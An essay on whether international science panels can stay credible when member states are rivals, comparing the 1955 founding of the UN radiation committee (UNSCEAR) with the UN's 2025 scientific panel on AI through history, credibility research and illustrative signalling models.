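# Can an international science panel on AI stay credible when its member states are rivals? Lessons from the UN radiation committee

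## Nuclear fallout, UNSCEAR and the UN panel on AI

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a committee of states that assesses how much ionizing radiation people receive and how it affects them. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and all three took seats on it. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a comparable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Panel), for another technology that great powers compete over. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Neither body can compel governments to act, so their influence depends on whether people, including governments that distrust one another, believe their findings. UNSCEAR can be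 judged on some seventy years of work, while the AI Panel's first report, from July 2026, is preliminary.

### Fallout, dose and the sievert

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into radioactive fragments, which are called fallout once they have drifted through the air and settled on the ground. A bomb exploded near the surface sucks up soil or coral, the fragments stick to the grains, and much of this debris lands downwind within a day or so. A very large explosion also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, where they spread around the globe and descend over months and years. People downwind may therefore get heavy fallout while the rest of the world gets a very thin layer. Some fragments decay within days, but strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its activity, and it ends up in bone because the body handles it much like calcium.

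The radiation from these fragments can knock electrons out of atoms, which is what "ionizing" means, and in living tissue it can damage DNA. A dose is the amount of radiation a body receives, weighted for the harm it can do, and is measured in sieverts. One sievert is a large dose, so most figures are given in thousandths, or millisieverts (mSv). The average person gets about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources such as radon gas, rocks and cosmic rays. Without treatment, a dose of four or five sieverts to the whole body within a short time kills about half the people who receive it. Documents from the 1950s use an older unit, the roentgen, which measures the ionization that X-rays and gamma rays cause in air. For a person standing in fallout, one roentgen is very roughly 10 mSv. The collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone in a population, measured in person-sieverts.

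Nobody disputes that large doses of radiation cause cancer. Researchers have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades and found more cancer at higher doses. The effect of small doses is harder to measure because cancer is common anyway. If a million people each receive 1 mSv, their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume a risk of fatal cancer of about 5 percent per sievert, which gives 50 deaths. But perhaps 200,000 of the million people will die of cancer in any case, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 400, so no study could find the extra 50. The estimate of 50 comes from extending a straight line through the data at higher doses down to zero.

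That line is the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is without risk. Regulators have mostly based their rules on it, as a cautious choice where direct evidence is lacking. Other scientists have proposed a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and a few think small doses are beneficial. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2026), in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, calls this last idea a fringe theory and argues that the US administration's general scepticism about regulation has given it visibility. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed revising its radiation protection rules. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear, in its appeal *TELL Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), objects that the draft would let the industry expose people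 to more radiation at its own discretion. The field's basic model is therefore still a political matter after seventy years.

### From Bikini to the General Assembly

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, then a UN trust territory under American administration. It was one of 67 tests the United States carried out in the islands between 1946 and 1958. According to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026), the UN human rights office puts their combined force at more than 7,000 Hiroshima bombs and was still calling for the release of classified records about the tests in October 2026.

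Fallout from the Bravo test fell on islanders and US servicemen on four northern atolls, which the journalist Nic Maclellan lists as Rongelap, Utirik, Rongerik and Ailinginae. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru (Lucky Dragon No. 5), about 82 nautical miles from the test area. By the time the boat reached Japan, its crew had signs of radiation sickness. Several went to hospital, and one died later that year. Press reports in Japan and the United States made fallout a public subject, probably for the first time.

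The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, was slow to explain what had happened. Two physicists, Joseph Rotblat in Britain and Ralph Lapp in the United States, worked out a good deal of it from measurements of the debris on the boat. They found far more debris than a bomb powered mainly by fusion would have produced. They concluded that the fusion stage had set off a second round of fission in ordinary uranium, which was why the bomb produced so much fallout. The July newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1955), a group concerned with the public consequences of scientific work, credited the two men and the boat with finally getting the Commission to reveal the hazard. It also reported Lapp's figures, which put the dose for a person who stayed 110 miles downwind of the explosion at about 3,700 roentgens in the first month, when a few hundred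 can kill.

Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, gave a different number in a speech in Chicago that June. He said fallout from all tests had exposed the average American to about 0.001 roentgen a year, about 1/15,000 of what the Commission allowed its own workers. Libby concluded that testing posed no real hazard to immediate health. Both numbers could be right, since Lapp was describing heavy local fallout and Libby the thin fallout that spread worldwide. Neither number showed how small doses affect heredity. The Commission's advisers expected no measurable increase in inherited defects. The Federation's newsletter remarked that opinion still differed, probably for lack of data.

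By then several people had asked for someone other than the testing states to investigate fallout. Fallout from tests in Nevada was turning up in the rain over Chicago. When two medical scientists at the University of Colorado warned that it had reached a level their state could no longer ignore, the governor said they should be arrested. On 6 March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a UN commission on the dangers of bomb tests. Its newsletter that month (Federation of American Scientists, 1955) listed three tasks for the commission. It would gather data and expert opinion on how much radiation the tests produced; evaluate the biological and genetic effects and establish an agreed danger threshold; and report to the General Assembly, with recommendations on how to stay below the threshold. Newspapers in Washington and Baltimore received the plan fairly warmly.

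Others followed quickly. Senator Frederick Payne of Maine introduced a resolution for a UN study in April. In May the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, announced that Sweden would propose one, perhaps with Norway and Denmark. The 29 Asian and African governments that met at Bandung, Indonesia, that spring went further and appealed for a suspension of the tests.

The American government answered on 21 June 1955, when Henry Cabot Lodge, its ambassador to the UN, announced that it would ask the next General Assembly to set up a procedure for collecting radiological information from states, along with the results of their national studies on health. Lodge repeated the Atomic Energy Commission's view that testing "is not a threat to human health" and said that regular publication could calm unjustified fears. The Federation welcomed the move the next day, but it also wanted an international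 panel of competent scientists to evaluate the information. Britain backed Lodge within a month. When a member of the House of Commons asked the government whether the tests should stop until the study's findings were reported, the minister replied that this "seems to be quite a different question" (Hansard, 1955).

Arguably, the committee began partly as a way for a state testing nuclear weapons to answer its critics without stopping its tests. This origin gave people reason to check the committee's science, though it does not show that the science was bad.

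India had asked for the subject to go on the Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with political and security questions, debated it in November. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the Australian delegate warned that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects. The original draft, from eight states, proposed a scientific committee of eleven members. Twenty delegations then secured an increase to fifteen, partly to bring in less developed countries. The UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) lists the fifteen: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan, whose fishermen's case had done much to prompt the debate, was not yet a member of the UN.

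After some argument over the terms of reference, the Assembly passed resolution 913 (X) on 3 December 1955. The official entry, the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), records its adoption without a vote. One later account gives the year as 1956, which is when the committee first met.

### UNSCEAR in outline

The members of UNSCEAR are states, each represented by a scientist, usually with alternates and advisers. The United States insisted on state membership in December 1955, and Britain agreed, during a dispute over whether the UN should pay $43,000 of travel costs. The US delegate argued that it should not, because the committee would be "a governmental body" whose scientists had been picked by governments and would not serve in their personal capacities.

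According to the UN Information Service in Vienna, the committee's task is "to undertake broad reviews of the sources of ionizing radiation" and of its effects on health and the environment. The committee meets in private once a year, now in Vienna. A small secretariat linked to the UN Environment Programme prepares the documents, the delegations review them, and the committee reports to the General Assembly. Membership had grown to 21 states by 2006 and has increased since.

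UNSCEAR estimates radiation doses and risks but has no power to set standards. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of experts outside the UN, recommends limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds the formal mandate for safety standards, as one of its officials pointed out when the two bodies marked UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary. National regulators then write the law. An UNSCEAR estimate can thus influence a hospital nurse's exposure limit, but only after several other bodies have made their own choices.

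The main reports, with the accidents that prompted some of them, are these:

| Report | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 1958 | First full assessment, with fallout from weapons tests at its centre |
| 1962 | Second full assessment, after further tests |
| 1988 | First estimates of doses from the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine |
| 2000 | Exposures and health effects from Chernobyl, as part of a general review |
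| 2008 | Updated findings on health after Chernobyl (published in 2011) |
| 2013 | The March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (published in 2014) |
| 2020/2021 | Fukushima again, with a decade of new data |

The IAEA's anniversary article *UNSCEAR* credits the committee's first two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout peaked that year, and UNSCEAR's 2000 report estimated that it had raised the average radiation dose worldwide to about 5 percent above the natural level. As the tests moved underground, the committee turned more to medicine, workplaces and accidents. It found that X-rays and other medical uses accounted for a major part of the artificial radiation people receive, and they still do. Its 2024 report includes a volume on second cancers after radiotherapy.

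### The AI Panel in outline

The General Assembly created the AI Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write an annual report for the Dialogue on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. The panel covers only non-military AI. It reviews existing research and, like UNSCEAR, sets no rules.

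An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them. They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN staff support the panel's work, but its findings do not need UN approval.

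The two bodies differ most plainly in their membership. UNSCEAR's members are states, each of which can send a different scientist from one year to the next. The AI Panel's members are individuals who serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for any government or employer, so the United States, China and Russia have no delegations on it. Governments still helped choose the members, since the Secretary-General considered their nominations and they made the appointments by voting in the General Assembly.

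On 1 July 2026, less than a week before the first Dialogue met in Geneva, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Ressa was blunter, telling UN News (2026) that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". The members support the text as a broad consensus, but none of them is committed to every sentence. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

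### A technology concentrated in two rival states

Training one of the most capable AI systems, a frontier model, takes enormous computing power: tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, running for weeks or months. Most of those chips stand in two countries. The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
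|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The first row covers only clusters that outsiders know about. The second counts all models equally, which probably makes the two leading countries look more evenly matched than their computing power suggests. Still, together they have 90 percent of the computing power and nearly 88 percent of the models, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose systems.

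Governments care about AI for reasons beyond trade. A country with its own computing power gains autonomy, leverage and security, as the panel notes, while one that rents it from abroad can lose access if the supplier withdraws. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. Each has at least 80 percent of the world market for its step. The same systems that write software can also help people attack it. An international finding that a certain kind of model is dangerous or safe could therefore help one rival and hurt the other.

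Most UN members today, like most members in 1955, did not build the technology and cannot inspect it, but will live with its effects. The two leading states in AI, the United States and China, are in a different position from the nuclear powers of 1955, which owned the bombs they tested and held the records. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Even if both governments agreed to tell the AI Panel everything they know, the panel would still have to ask the companies for information.

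## What credibility means when the members are rivals

Most governments cannot check a panel's figures on fallout or AI, and most people affected by either are even less able to. Both have to decide whether to believe the people who produced the figures. This is hard even when those people have no stake in the answer, and on a panel of rival states every member's government has one.

### Credibility and its neighbours

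A panel is credible to the extent that its audience has good reason to believe its findings and does believe them. The definition needs both conditions because people may distrust sound work, or trust careless work without asking where its numbers came from.

Accuracy is separate from credibility, since a finding is accurate if it fits the facts, whether or not anyone believes it. Willard Libby's 1955 figure for the average American's exposure to fallout may well have been about right, but he sat on the commission that ran the weapons programme, so a listener with no other information had little reason to rely on it. A panel can also weigh all the evidence of its day honestly, persuade everyone and still turn out to be wrong.

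Governments can also accept a panel or a text without believing its findings. When the General Assembly appointed the AI Panel's members, 117 states, including Russia and China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against (Euronews, 2026). The panel had not yet published anything, so the votes in favour cannot have expressed belief in its findings.

A panel is legitimate when those affected accept that it was set up and run fairly. Its findings are relevant when they are useful for decisions that governments face. A government's secret study of a rival's AI models may be very relevant to its own ministers but have no legitimacy abroad.

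The three terms come from research on why officials use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. They treat salience (their word for relevance), credibility and legitimacy as judgements that each audience makes by its own standards, though people are more willing to trust what others already trust. Few people can evaluate a technical finding directly, so most judge it by how the panel worked, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before.

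Cash and colleagues define credibility entirely as a matter of perception. This report also requires that there be good reason for the perception. The addition is necessary when member states are rivals, because a government with a large press office can create a perception without good reason.

Their main finding is that an assessment can fail if any one of the three qualities falls below its threshold. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention, for example, largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they did not care about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body for assessing climate research, put great effort into peer review in its early years, but developing countries still complained that too few of their scientists took part. A year later, Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*,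 concluded that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise all three qualities at once. This is difficult because raising one often lowers another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science.

*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* describes a similar case, in which a committee of specialists advising the World Health Organization's malaria programme considered two schemes for preventive drug treatment. Technically good evidence was not enough for full agreement, because the members also cared whether it answered the policy question and whether the process for weighing it was fair.

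Later researchers have doubted how much the framework explains. In one set of interviews, policymakers put credibility and legitimacy well below practical matters such as whether research was applicable and timely. Tangney replied in *What use is CRELE?* (the acronym stands for credibility, relevance and legitimacy) by pointing to ambiguities in how people use the framework. Sarkki and colleagues (2015), in *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, observed that a body can work on all three qualities and still have no impact, and they added a fourth, repeated interaction over time. The interviews are a fair warning against assuming that officials worry much about credibility, but they dealt with scientific research in general. A government reading a text that its rivals helped to write can't take its honesty for granted, as an official choosing among university studies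 probably can with most of them.

### Three audiences

A panel on a contested technology has at least three audiences. Rival governments want to know who could have slanted the text. Specialists want to see the methods and data, and people exposed to the hazard want to know whether the findings apply to them. A panel can satisfy some of these audiences and lose the trust of others, as three invented cases illustrate.

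In the first case, leading scientists from one alliance estimate that fallout will cause 2,000 cancers a year, and they publish every step of the calculation. Specialists everywhere can repeat the calculation, and they accept the result. The rival alliance took no part in the work and dismisses the figure as propaganda.

Both alliances then send delegates to a new panel. After a month of argument, the delegates agree that fallout "may be of concern and deserves further study". Neither government objects, but the specialists are unimpressed because no measurement could show the statement to be wrong.

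Finally, a panel might correctly estimate the average dose across a group of islands, and governments and specialists might both believe it. But the families on one atoll eat fish and coconuts from a place that received ten times the average. Nobody asked them what they eat, and they see no reason to trust a number that does not describe them. Cash and colleagues describe a similar disagreement on the Great Plains, where state officials would trust their geological survey's assessment of an aquifer because the survey has the best geologists and peer review, while local landowners would reply that the geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

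Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the AI Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. On this view, seeking neutral wording was itself a political act. Such wording may be easier for governments to accept, but the panel can lose readers who want to know whom to hold responsible.

### What a reluctant signature is worth

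Most people would count rivalry among its members against a panel. It can also help, because a finding is more believable when a state that it embarrasses has signed it. The argument needs five premises:

1. The audience knows what each state would like the panel to find.
2. Each state has scientists who can tell, at least roughly, whether the finding is true.
3. A state that dislikes the finding can refuse to sign it.
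4. Such a state is much more likely to sign if the finding is true than if it is false. It gains nothing by endorsing a falsehood that hurts it, whereas refusing to endorse a truth may make it look foolish when others publish the evidence.
5. The finding is definite enough to hurt.

If all five hold, the signature is strong evidence, and the reader does not have to think the state honest.

The idea goes back to the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), who asked in *The Value of Biased Information* how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He found that in some reasonable circumstances she should prefer advisers who share her leanings. Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn her in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a general who has liked every previous bomb test advises against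 the next one, something is probably badly wrong with it.

The same general's approval of a test is worth much less. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much a biased adviser can convey, and *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) built on their result. In the simplest version, the harm from some activity lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants a response that matches it. A state knows the true value but would like a response 0.1 lower. If the public took exact figures at face value, the state would report a figure 0.1 too low. The public would learn to add 0.1, the state would lower its figure further, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

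A coarse message can still be credible. In this example, the state can credibly report at most whether the harm is above or below 0.7. The public responds to "below" with 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the harm is exactly 0.7, the state would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which message it sends. It prefers to say "below" when the harm is lower and "above" when it is higher, so its reports are true. If the state wants a response at least 0.25 lower than the harm warrants, it cannot credibly report anything. Governments' conflicting interests may therefore make a negotiated text vague even when the science is good.

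Krishna and Morgan added a second adviser. Both advisers know the truth, and they speak in public, one after the other. When both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does as well by asking only the less biased one, since neither adviser wants to correct the other's slant. When they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. Krishna and Morgan's 2001 version adds that the whole truth may come out if the advisers can rebut each other in an extended debate.

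This is encouraging for a committee with Americans and Russians on it, but the decision maker in the model hears each adviser separately, while UNSCEAR's delegations meet in private and publish a single text. The public therefore has to guess how hard they argued before agreeing.

Two further results bear on who should have a seat. The states that know most about a technology usually have the most at stake in it. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, show that a leader may do better to keep an informed but biased adviser than a friendlier one who knows less, provided the bias stays below a certain level. Evans and Reiche, in *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, find that an adviser who leans against the decision maker's initial view is only sometimes the better choice. Such an adviser is better when only coarse information is available, because he or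 she then gathers more of it on average. A state that suspects its rival of hiding something has a similar reason to gather more information.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often states sign findings they dislike.

Suppose a reader thinks the harm from some technology is as likely to be serious as not. A state that gains from playing the harm down signs the statement "the harm is serious" in 60 of every 100 cases where it is true and 10 of every 100 where it is false. Of these 70 signed statements, 60 are true, so a signature should raise the reader's belief that the harm is serious from 50 to about 86 percent. For any reader who starts at even odds, the new belief is the chance of a signature if the statement is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of a signature if it is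 false.

| Signature | Chance if the statement is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the statement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that gains from playing harm down signs "the harm is serious" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| A state that gains from alarm signs "the harm is serious" | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| A state that gains from denial signs "no serious harm" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Two such states both sign "no serious harm" | 0.81 | 0.49 | 62% |

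If the reluctant state and the eager one both sign a statement that the harm is serious, belief reaches about 88 percent, only two points more than with the reluctant state's signature alone. The last row applies only if the two states decide separately. If the second copies the first, its signature adds nothing and belief stays at 56 percent.

The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A sceptic who gave the statement a 10 percent chance of being true would raise that to 40 percent after the reluctant signature, compared with 86 percent for the even-handed reader. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same text and still disagree about whether it is probably true.

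A refusal to sign is also evidence, so giving a reluctant state a seat is something of a risk. In the first row, the state refuses in 40 of the 100 cases where the harm is serious and in 90 of the 100 where it is not. A reader who learns of the refusal should lower her belief that the harm is serious from 50 to about 31 percent, which in those 40 cases moves her further from the truth. If a state would refuse whatever the evidence, its refusal should not change her belief. The United States voted against the AI Panel before the panel had found anything, so its vote is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

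### Where the premises fail

The first premise, that the audience knows each state's interest, has some experimental support. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (2018) describes an experiment in which an expert recommended one of two actions to a person who could also reject both. People partly discounted advice that matched the expert's known bias, but it still influenced them. Biased experts lied more when people were unsure whether the expert was biased. States rarely announce what they hope a panel will find, and outsiders can guess wrong.

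A state may also trade its signature for something else. Vreeland and Dreher argue in their book on the UN Security Council that powerful governments reward poorer members who vote with them with more aid, some of it through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. A delegation might likewise accept a dose estimate in return for an unrelated favor. Suppose that the reluctant state in the example trades its signature in three cases out of ten, whatever the evidence. It then signs 72 of 100 true statements and 37 of 100 false ones, and its signature raises belief in a statement to 66 percent instead of 86. Trades over technical estimates may be rarer than trades in the Security Council, where votes are openly political, but the public will discount a signature even if it only suspects a trade.

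Rivals may also want the same answer. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on almost everything, but both were testing bombs and stood to gain from low estimates of the harm. Critics who accuse UNSCEAR's members of sharing a pro-nuclear interest are raising this problem. The United States and China might both welcome a finding that frontier models pose no serious danger, though each would like to hear that the other's models pose one.

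But when members share an interest in denying harm, the panel's warnings become more credible, even as its reassurances become less so. Suppose two states that both gain from denial decide separately to sign the statement "the harm is serious". If the first row's values of 0.6 and 0.1 apply to each state, belief that the harm is serious rises to about 97 percent. Readers who suspect a committee of favouring the industry therefore have more reason to believe its warnings than its reassurances.

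The last premise fails when a statement is too vague to embarrass anyone. If the text reads "serious harm cannot be excluded", the reluctant state might sign it with probability 0.95 if the harm is serious and 0.85 if it is not. A reader who starts at even odds would then put the probability of serious harm at only about 53 percent after seeing the signature. Delegates who need each other's agreement have good reason to replace a definite sentence with a vague one, and the number of signatures stays the same when they do.

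There is little evidence from real politics. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) examined how the approval ratings of American presidents changed at the start of military disputes between 1946 and 2001. Ratings changed more when the Security Council passed a supportive resolution while its veto-holding members' foreign policy preferences were further from those of the United States. This fits the idea that support counts for more when it comes from an unlikely source. But approving of a president is very different from believing a scientific finding, and the theory is less secure than the data. *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (Chapman 2007) presented a formal model of how audiences respond to such institutions. The model contains errors, and in a corrected version an institution's leanings may make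 no difference to its effect on public opinion.

### Distance from governments

Many people would rather keep governments out of the panel altogether, because they think it can be credible only if its members owe nothing to any state. Every government has something to gain or lose from findings on a strategic technology, and delegates depend on their governments for their posts. Outsiders cannot see the negotiations, so they cannot tell whether a government accepted a finding reluctantly because of the evidence or agreed to it as part of a bargain.

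The negotiators who designed the AI Panel fought over how much influence governments should have on it. Oweke (2026), who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel, and a larger role for governments in nominating experts. The richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. A country with few well-known AI researchers cannot count on a seat for one of its own scientists, so a role for its government may look like the surest way to be heard. Keeping the panel at a distance from governments reassures specialists but can reduce its legitimacy in such countries.

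Oweke accepts that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility but warns that complete isolation can make a panel's findings irrelevant to policymakers. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that scientific rigour alone does not win political support. They proposed two reports. UN member states would help to write a broad one over several years, and independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrow one every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. They admitted that the first would be slower and less independent, but thought that governments would take more notice of findings they had helped to produce. They also warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN, which is rather close to what the General Assembly later created, might dilute the material on risk without gaining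 the political benefits of UN membership.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a compromise in which independent experts would draft the annual report and a council of 40 states would review it. They wanted the leading AI countries to hold council seats by custom, since leaving them out would "significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy".

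Climate policy offers a little support for involving governments. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, note that China's Politburo devoted a study session to climate change for the first time after the IPCC's 2007 report. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports, so China had a part in the process, but it is hard to know whether that participation led to the study session. Pouget and colleagues also mention a drawback of involving governments, which is that the IPCC has been accused of making its forecasts too optimistic in pursuit of political compromise.

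UNSCEAR is close to governments but does not set safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this separation of science from standard-setting with preserving trust in the committee through periods of tension. That is plausible, since a state has less to fear from a dose estimate than from a binding limit, but the brief asserts the effect without testing it.

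Even a panel with no government delegates may have a reputation for leaning one way. Fang and Stone point out that international organisations do not bear the costs of the policies they urge, so governments suspect them of raising the alarm too easily and may dismiss even a true warning as what everyone expected. Fang and Stone find that a government can believe the warning in one set of conditions, when the warning leads it to hand the decision to its own experts and those experts are probably keener on drastic measures than the organisation is. The organisation then has reason to stay quiet unless it sees a crisis. This does not work if the domestic experts are neutral or prefer to do nothing. By this logic, a warning from the AI Panel might most easily persuade a government whose own AI officials are more worried than the panel.

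A panel kept at a distance from governments can still have ties to industry, so the absence of diplomats will do little to reassure readers who distrust AI companies. According to Oweke, four of the AI Panel's forty experts work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of those companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

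The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, as UN News notes, so no American or Chinese government signature appears under a finding that is awkward for that government. If a member who works for a company endorsed a specific warning about that company's products, readers could treat the endorsement much like the reluctant signature in the example. But the July 2026 report commits no member to every sentence, so readers cannot tell which members accepted which warnings.

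## What rival states allow a panel to ask

Governments can influence a panel before it has members or data by deciding what it may study. A state that fears a certain finding can keep the question off the panel's agenda instead of arguing with the scientists later. States negotiated hard over the terms of reference, the written list of tasks, for both UNSCEAR and the AI Panel. Both lists leave out military questions, but in different ways, and the AI Panel has lost more as a result than UNSCEAR did.

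### The contest of November 1955

The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists eight sponsors of the draft resolution that the First Committee debated: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Apart from Sweden, which was neutral, the sponsors were the United States and its military allies.

The memorandum that the United States had sent with its request to put the subject on the agenda already stated that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". India's delegate, Krishna Menon, read this back to the meeting on 4 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955). Other delegates had argued that people are already surrounded by natural radiation. Menon replied that the danger lay in a departure from the level to which the body had adapted, just as a drop in temperature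 can make people ill. He added that those who called present levels safe could not promise that levels would stay the same. Even Australia, one of the sponsors, was less certain than the memorandum. Its delegate said there was apparently no cause for alarm, but that it was hardly justifiable to accept that conclusion without discussion, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

The Soviet Union wanted the resolution to distinguish between radiation from bomb tests and radiation from peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, said the two were "as much unlike as a hurricane and a fan". He called test explosions the chief source of radioactivity and wanted the Assembly to respond to the public demand to stop them. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, saw no justification for separating the sources, since a genetic mutation caused by a reactor mattered, in his view, as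 much as one caused by fallout.

Each man had a scientific point that suited his government. A given dose to the same tissue does much the same harm whether it comes from a bomb or a reactor, so a committee on radiation has to count both. But a government deciding what to do needs to know how much each source contributes, because it can stop testing bombs without closing its X-ray departments. A single total would also have made fallout look minor. The Soviet Union was testing bombs too, and it probably risked little by proposing a ban it expected Washington to refuse.

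On the tests themselves, Dixon said that military questions were "quite out of place", and the Americans said a ban on atomic weapons was a matter for the Disarmament Commission. Indonesia and Syria proposed their own amendment on test explosions, which the First Committee rejected by 36 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions (the corrected count).

India's most important proposal, that the new committee evaluate the incoming reports collectively, drew less attention. Without such a task, the committee might receive an American report that found fallout harmless and a Soviet one that found it dangerous, and simply publish both. Dixon objected that even the geneticists of a single country could hardly agree. He said the first job was to establish the facts, and the committee could judge for itself how useful each report was. Geneticists did disagree, and a forced consensus might have been worthless.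 But a government whose own experts were reassuring about fallout had little to gain from a collective evaluation of their work.

One dispute, over which states could send the committee information, lasted until the plenary meeting on 3 December. The draft allowed information only from members of the UN or its specialized agencies, which excluded the People's Republic of China, with about a fifth of the world's people. India moved to delete the restriction. The United States replied that this would reopen political issues the General Assembly had already settled, meaning who represented China. The Assembly rejected India's proposal by seven votes.

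| Proposal on the terms of reference | From | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treat bomb fallout separately from peaceful radiation | Soviet Union | Not in the final text |
| Call on states to seek a ban on nuclear weapons and, as a first step, on tests | Soviet Union | Not in the final text |
| Amendment on test explosions | Indonesia and Syria | Lost, 16 to 36, with 7 abstentions |
| Cover protection from radiation and treatment of radiation sickness | Soviet Union | Not in the final text |
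| Evaluate reports collectively | India | Not in the final text |
| Let the committee take up "other relevant matters" | India | India did not press it |
| Delete "if appropriate" from the duty to report every year | India | Sponsors accepted it |
| Accept information from any source | India | Lost, 21 to 28, with 8 abstentions |
| Remove the limits on who receives the committee's documents | India | Lost, 22 to 30, with 7 abstentions |

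The sponsors thus conceded very little on the committee's tasks, though they lost a vote on its size. Deleting "if appropriate" was a gain because it removed an excuse for staying silent in an awkward year.

### What the resolution allowed

Resolution 913 (X) asked the committee to collect national reports on radiation levels and on radiation's effects on people and their environment. The committee was also to recommend uniform methods for taking samples and counting radioactivity, judge how useful each report was, and point out gaps in the research. It had to report progress every year and produce a summary by July 1958. The resolution gave it no instruments of its own. The Philippines had suggested a UN monitoring service with posts where national measurements were lacking, but its delegate told the General Assembly that it had not pressed the idea, for the sake of harmony.

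This was much less than the Federation of American Scientists had asked for in March, because the committee was not told to set a danger threshold. Kuznetsov listed the text's defects at length but voted for it, saying it would have a useful influence on cooperation.

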